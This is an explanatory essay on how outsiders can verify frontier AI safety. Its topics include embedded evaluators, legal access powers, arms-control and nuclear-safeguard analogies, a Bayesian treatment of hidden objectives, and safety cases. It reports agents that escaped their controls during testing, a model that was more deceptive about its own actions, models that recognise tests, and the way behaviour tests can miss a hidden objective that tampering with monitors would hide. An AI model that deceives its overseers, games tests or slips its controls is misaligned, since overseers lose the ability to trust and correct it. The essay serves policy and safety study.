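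Anthropic replies that it requires evaluators of frontier models to be economically and operationally independent. It also requires expertise, sufficient access and freedom to publish, although evaluators at its lowest level of access need permission to publish. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. He leaves readers to judge Goodfire's motives. Whatever they were, an evaluator has a possible conflict of interest if its host might one day buy it, and a contract for the current project cannot fully remove that conflict.

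Another problem is the size of METR's team. Anthropic compares METR's role with that of the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

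If evaluators can draw a random sample from a complete set of records, six people can do the few hundred checks that will probably expose a fairly common problem, however large the company is. The same six people cannot examine every internal system for an unexpected problem, and a random sample will usually miss a single serious incident among millions of ordinary sessions. Hosting evaluators from several organisations helps, and both companies have started to do so. But few organisations are qualified, and Charnock and colleagues expect embedded work to take staff away from research and from testing models before release.

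### A dispute over contact with evaluators

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denied.

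OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* said an internal investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. The three also published a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

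Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company must be able to punish real leaks, particularly once visitors work in its offices. But the dismissals could make embedded evaluation less informative even if they were justified. An employee who does not know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible. The three former employees warned of this effect on their colleagues.

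The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would protect evaluators from retaliation, but not the employees who speak to them. METR's proposal of 14 October would help by letting evaluators interview staff in private. Contracts could also list what employees may share, so that both sides know the limits before they talk. An employee accused of exceeding those limits could then ask someone outside management, such as a board member, to decide the matter.

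### Access that a company cannot refuse

All embedded assessments so far have been voluntary. OpenAI links its November agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the accord in September. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force. A company that found its evaluators too inconvenient could reduce their access and face mainly bad publicity.

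The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2026. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, it can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the documents are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could give experts information that a company would rather keep private. But neither article gives the experts a right to work in the company's offices, and evaluating a model may reveal little about how staff respond to alerts.

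Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor must check whether the developer complies with the state's law, which requires it to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer still hires the auditor, so the law solves only part of the problem of independence.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued the company on 16 November, the same day that OpenAI announced its four agreements. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are incidents reported by OpenAI, not 80 confirmed attacks on other organisations. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading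 the public about its safety and wants a judge to order changes to its practices, but no court has ruled on any of the state's claims. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state argues that the full extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published technical and independent reports on the incident (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* carries a similar statement). A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and its staff to testify under oath, but it is slow and concentrates on past conduct. An embedded evaluator could find a weakness before anyone exploits it.

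Legal pressure may also discourage voluntary openness. California's complaint cites, among other things, monitoring problems that OpenAI had disclosed. Charnock and colleagues warn that courts can order evaluators to hand over their records, as a US court did with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. If such records exist only at companies that invite evaluators, a cautious lawyer might advise against inviting evaluators. Requiring every large developer to host them would remove most of this disadvantage. A law could also give companies some credit for promptly reporting and fixing problems, while still holding them liable for the harm those problems caused.

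Legal powers to make companies cooperate would work best as a backup to voluntary arrangements. Evaluators learn a great deal from informal cooperation, which a legal order cannot easily produce. But they need recourse when a company refuses an important request, and now they can usually only mention the refusal in a report.

### What would show that inside access works?

METR and Redwood Research could start by going back to OpenAI to test whether it has fixed the gaps they found, and whether the fixes still work after later changes to its systems. They could then publish the results. Retesting should take much less time than the original pilot, because the evaluators already know what to test.

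Apollo's two reports will be a harder test. Outsiders should check how many records were searched, how those records were chosen and what share of planted violations the search caught. The reports should also list the requests that OpenAI refused and the employee statements that it would not confirm. If Apollo publishes a serious problem that OpenAI had not disclosed, that would be good evidence that an evaluator can discover and reveal something unwelcome under these terms. A report that describes no serious problems but has had most of its evidence removed would be weak evidence of safety.

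An experiment could measure how much employee-like access adds. Two teams of equal size and skill would assess the same model and the same company for three months, one with that access and one from outside. A separate panel would check whether the problems they reported were real and how serious each was. If the inside team found many serious problems that the outside team missed, the cost and security risk of hosting evaluators would be easier to justify. If the two teams found nearly the same problems, developers could reasonably spend the money on better outside tests.

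Evaluators should also file a sealed list of the systems they examined, noting which they considered sound, and the systems they were not allowed to see. An independent body could compare this list with the company's incidents over the following year. Several serious incidents in systems the evaluators had considered sound would mean that their approval was worth little. If most of the incidents came from systems they were not allowed to see, the next contract should give evaluators access to those systems.

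## How much evidence is enough, and when does doubt go too far?

Even evaluators who got all the access they asked for would have to decide when they had seen enough evidence. Much of the dispute about verifying AI comes from different answers to that question, because people who want proof will reject checks that people who want early warning would welcome.

The claim that an agent stays within its permissions could be held to one of three standards. Proof would rule out every situation in which the agent might exceed them. Detection in time to respond requires only that, if the agent exceeds its permissions in a way that could do serious harm, somebody notices early enough to prevent most of that harm. Bare trust means accepting the developer's word. Nobody can provide proof for a frontier model, and trust involves no verification, which leaves detection in time. The argument should be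 about which violations are serious, how quickly verifiers must notice them and how often they may fail.

### "Effective verification" in arms control

The United States has long judged arms control treaties by the middle standard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. The State Department applied this test to New START, a 2010 treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons. In its testimony to Congress, *The New START Treaty*, the test was whether the United States could detect significant cheating well before it threatened national security. According to the testimony, the inspections and data exchanges would also reveal lesser violations that could become dangerous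 if nobody noticed them.

A treaty can pass this test even if some small violations escape detection. US law also treats verification as a matter of degree. The U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance* requires the Secretary of State to report how far the country can verify each agreement. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, calls total certainty "unobtainable" and asks what scale of evasion would matter militarily. Sensor data can't settle that question, so the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* separates monitoring, or gathering data, from verification, which it describes as a political judgement about whether a country is complying.

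Detecting a violation in time is useful only if somebody then responds. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, the American strategist Fred Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator who expects the gains from cheating to outweigh the consequences. In 1983 the United States spotted a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, but the Soviet Union did not admit until 1989 that the radar broke the treaty limiting missile defences. Monitoring had worked in this case, but the response was slow. Cold War sceptics nevertheless cited such cases as evidence that verification had failed, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* lists missile-tracking radar among the violations that treaties had not deterred.

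### Eight kilograms and one month

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets numerical goals for timely detection. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. The agency sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If that much material goes missing in a form nearly ready for use in a weapon, inspectors aim to detect the loss within a month. They allow three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium, since a state would need longer to turn these into a weapon. The thresholds are open to argument (the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium), but it is clear what the inspectors are trying to detect and how fast.

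For years, Iraq appeared to meet the agency's requirements. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha, accounted for the declared material and found none missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same site. The earlier inspectors had missed it because they measured only what Iraq declared, not because they measured badly.

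The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, often 24 hours, and take dust samples that may contain traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states now have such a protocol in force. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

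Verification can also get weaker. Inspections under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles ended in 2001, ten years after the two sides eliminated the missiles. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), the treaty was then vulnerable to violation, and the United States learned of a Russian violation after 2010.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recommends the IAEA's approach for AI chips. An IAEA seal shows that somebody has opened a container, even though it can't keep a determined person out. Ansari argues that monitoring hardware should likewise reveal tampering but need not be tamper-proof. This is much more realistic when the other party is a state with its own chip engineers. Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside the chips would still take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach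 enough chips.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Compute fits the nuclear model fairly well. The training run of 10^26 operations in the earlier examples takes 5.4 million chip-days over 90 days. An agreement could treat that amount of compute as its significant quantity and require detection within 30 days, while two thirds of the run remained. But unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, which depends on physics, the compute needed for a given capability falls every year, so governments would have to keep lowering this threshold.

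Nuclear safeguards standards fit trained models badly because people can copy software. An inventory would show that 8 kilograms of plutonium had been stolen, but it would still balance after someone copied a model's weights, because the original would still be in place. The copy is also usable as soon as it reaches suitable chips, so verifiers may not have a month, or even a day, to notice the theft.

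Unlike plutonium, an AI system may behave differently during an inspection. Nuclear safeguards also define a "significant quantity" of material, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for bad behaviour by AI. An agent that opens one locked file may have done nothing important, or it may have read the keys to a bank's payment system.

### What two checks can do to a doubt

Without proof, verifiers can still change how likely a claim is. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. For a hypothesis H, such as "this model has a hidden objective", and a result E:

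P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [ P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H) ]

Suppose a verifier starts with a 20 per cent probability that a model has a hidden objective. A behavioural test passes 70 per cent of models that have one and 95 per cent of models that do not. A second check uses internal evidence, and it comes back clean for 10 per cent of models with a hidden objective and 95 per cent of those without. The calculation is easiest to follow with 1,000 imaginary models:

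| Stage | Models with a hidden objective | Models without one | Share with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Passed the behavioural test | 140 | 760 | 16% |
| Also clean on the internal check | 14 | 722 | 2% |

Passing the behavioural test is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective, because most models pass whether or not they have one. Passing the internal check is much stronger evidence, because only one in ten models with a hidden objective passes it.

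All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real rates for a frontier model. The starting figure is also a matter of judgement. A verifier who began at 50 per cent would end at about 7 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the two checks fail independently. Suppose that whatever enables a model with a hidden objective to pass the behavioural test also makes its internal activity look normal. The internal check then comes back clean for 133 of the 140 models with a hidden objective and 722 of the 760 without, so the share of passing models that have one stays at 16 per cent. If this common cause applies to half of the 140, the share falls only to about 9 per cent. Before adding a second check, verifiers should therefore ask whether whatever could defeat the first would also defeat the second.

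### From "this cannot be proved" to "nothing can be known"

Some sceptics conclude from the lack of proof that the evidence is worthless, and they have a serious reason. Under the assumptions of the indistinguishability theorem, more tests of the same kind add nothing, yet a long clean record may still reassure people. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) describes the same danger in arms control. On this view, a weak check can be worse than none, because people who wrongly believe that a threat has shrunk are unlikely to develop other tools to reduce it, and a country that expects to escape detection has more reason to cheat.

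But the theorem covers only behavioural evidence. Even a behavioural test can be informative, because some models with a hidden objective will behave in ways that reveal it.

To be consistent, a sceptic who treats a bad result as alarming must also give a good one some weight, though perhaps very little. In the example, 60 models with a hidden objective and 40 without one fail the behavioural test, so a failure raises the probability of a hidden objective from 20 to 60 per cent. Averaged over passes and failures, the probability must still be 20 per cent, so a pass must lower it. OpenAI treated bad results as informative in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment and was more deceptive about its own actions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently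 Aligned*.

Giving up on imperfect verification has drawbacks too. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, predicts that now that New START has expired without a replacement, the United States and Russia will probably fall back on mutual distrust and worst-case assumptions about each other's arsenals.

A better argument for refusing to proceed depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that a model has a hidden objective, B the benefit of deploying a sound model and L the loss from deploying one with such an objective. Deployment is worthwhile on average only if:

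p < B / (B + L)

At 16 per cent, the loss must be less than about five times the benefit, while at 2 per cent it can be about 50 times. If the loss could include human extinction, even one in a million might be too much. Some experts think the danger is far greater. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, in The News International, reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI safety institute, puts the probability of extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50 per cent. It adds that nobody can test such predictions. A developer can usually wait and gather more evidence, but nobody can reverse an extinction. So if the harm has no limit, residual doubt can be reason enough not to proceed.

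How far this applies depends on whether the harm is really unlimited. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, thinks companies should train models with reinforcement learning only if they can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. He says that if this is hard to guarantee, that is the company's problem. thezvi would accept some expected damage if the company can easily pay for it and does, but considers the situation very different if an accident might wreck the internet.

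The argument from stakes is about what to do, and it does not support the claim that nothing can be known. Even when the stakes are enormous, cutting p from 16 to 2 per cent reduces the expected loss from each deployment by almost 90 per cent. People who make the argument also have to compare proceeding with what would really happen otherwise, since a pause that binds one developer may leave a less careful one in the lead. If no possible observation would lower p far enough to satisfy them, they are in effect proposing a ban and should argue for it openly.

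### From "we can switch it off" to "we know how it behaves"

Optimists can make the opposite mistake of concluding that an AI system's behaviour is well enough understood because it runs on other people's machines and those people can stop it.

This argument has some merit. Engineers often work safely with unpredictable things by keeping them where they can do little damage. An agent that can reach only one folder of backed-up files can't do much harm, whatever its objectives. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) applies similar reasoning to training. The company is less certain of a model's alignment at that stage, so it relies more on monitoring and sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and it now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. These measures reduce L in the formula, and a smaller L can justify going ahead with the same p.

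Shutdown controls and limited permissions can reduce harm, but they don't change p, the probability that an agent has a hidden objective. An agent stops when somebody cuts the power whether or not it has one, so a successful shutdown leaves a 20 per cent probability at 20 per cent. This matters when a developer grants more permissions. Suppose an agent has worked in one folder for a year without trouble, and the company now gives it access to the payment system. The year showed mostly that the agent could do little harm in that folder. If managers read it as evidence of good character, they will remove the limits that had kept the harm small.

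A switch also has to work before the harm is complete. Shutting down OpenAI's agents in July did not undo the exposure of the secrets they had already read. The company later set a time limit for dealing with alerts, which is a form of timely detection, though the limit is in minutes and the IAEA allows months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers.

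### How researchers caught Volkswagen

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements of the exhaust from three diesel cars, taken with portable equipment on American roads. They did the work for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation that had expected American diesels to do well. Two of the cars were Volkswagens that had met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in a laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it unlikely that the equipment or the roads explained the Volkswagens' results.

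Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software. Regulators tested the cars again and still found high emissions. In September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next diesel models, the company admitted that its software detected the official test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running, and ran the full emission controls only when these matched the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

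The cars had passed the official test for years, and repeating it would have produced more passes. A limited doubt exposed the cheating, rather than a general doubt about whether anyone can ever know what a car emits. The limited doubt had three parts. The claim was that these cars met the limit in ordinary driving. The check could fail because a test on rollers differs from a real journey in ways that a car can detect. A reading on the road would settle the matter. The BMW's result is important because it shows that a car could pass the road test.

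A useful sceptic about AI names the claim in doubt, gives a reason to doubt it and says what evidence would be enough. A critic might say, "You claim that this agent breaks its permissions in fewer than one session in 10,000. Your mock office looks artificial, so the agent may recognise it as a test. Show me a random sample of 30,000 real sessions without a violation and I will accept the claim." A developer can act on that, but not on the objection that the agent might be deceiving everyone in a way that no observation could reveal. That objection may be true, and it belongs in the decision about how much risk to accept, but it doesn't help anyone improve a check. Nuclear inspectors could act on the criticism that their predecessors in Iraq saw only declared material, and the Additional Protocol was the result.

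OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff found new kinds of failure, which existing tests had missed, during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. The parallel with Volkswagen is limited, because a car produces exhaust on every journey and an instrument can measure it directly, while a hidden objective may affect one session in a million and no instrument measures it with nearly as much confidence.

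### Safety cases

A safety case sets out this kind of reasoning before a system goes into use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used such documents for decades, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as a way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A simple case for an agent might contain:

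| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent will not cause serious harm in this customer's systems over the next three months. |
| Argument | It can reach only backed-up files. Monitors notice attempts to go further, and staff can stop it before an attempt succeeds. |
| Evidence | Results of outsiders' attempts to break the restrictions, the share of planted violations that monitors caught, and response times in unannounced drills |

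This case can hold even if the agent has a hidden objective. It also gives a sceptic specific claims to challenge. If the monitors caught only half of the planted violations, the argument would fail at a known point and the developer would know what to repair.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities make it hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the practices OpenAI wants the documentation to cover. Developers would check training data for tasks that reward cheating, and limit how often a model may recognise tests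 before the run has to stop. They would also use their own models to attack their sandboxes, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

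The proposal leaves out a great deal, including internal use and public release. thezvi calls it a good aspirational list but doubts that completing every item would make a sufficiently advanced model safe. One worry is that a list of risks includes only those that somebody thought of. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, and would count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Counting blocked attempts would improve the evidence, since we can learn as much about the model from them as from successful ones.

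A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009 an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. One cause was that people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for over 30 years. According to The News International, David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, likewise thinks the main problem at AI companies is culture rather than a missing rule.

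By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Its own managers still judge whether that evidence is enough. Outsiders have a small part so far, since OpenAI describes the work of Apollo and the other embedded evaluators as complementing its safety cases. At the lower assurance levels, even an independent reviewer would have to trust the company for much of the evidence.

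OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but outsiders can't verify them because the company calculated them with internal code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories. Until outsiders can reproduce the scores, they would have to trust each company to say when its model had reached a threshold and evidence of safeguards was due.
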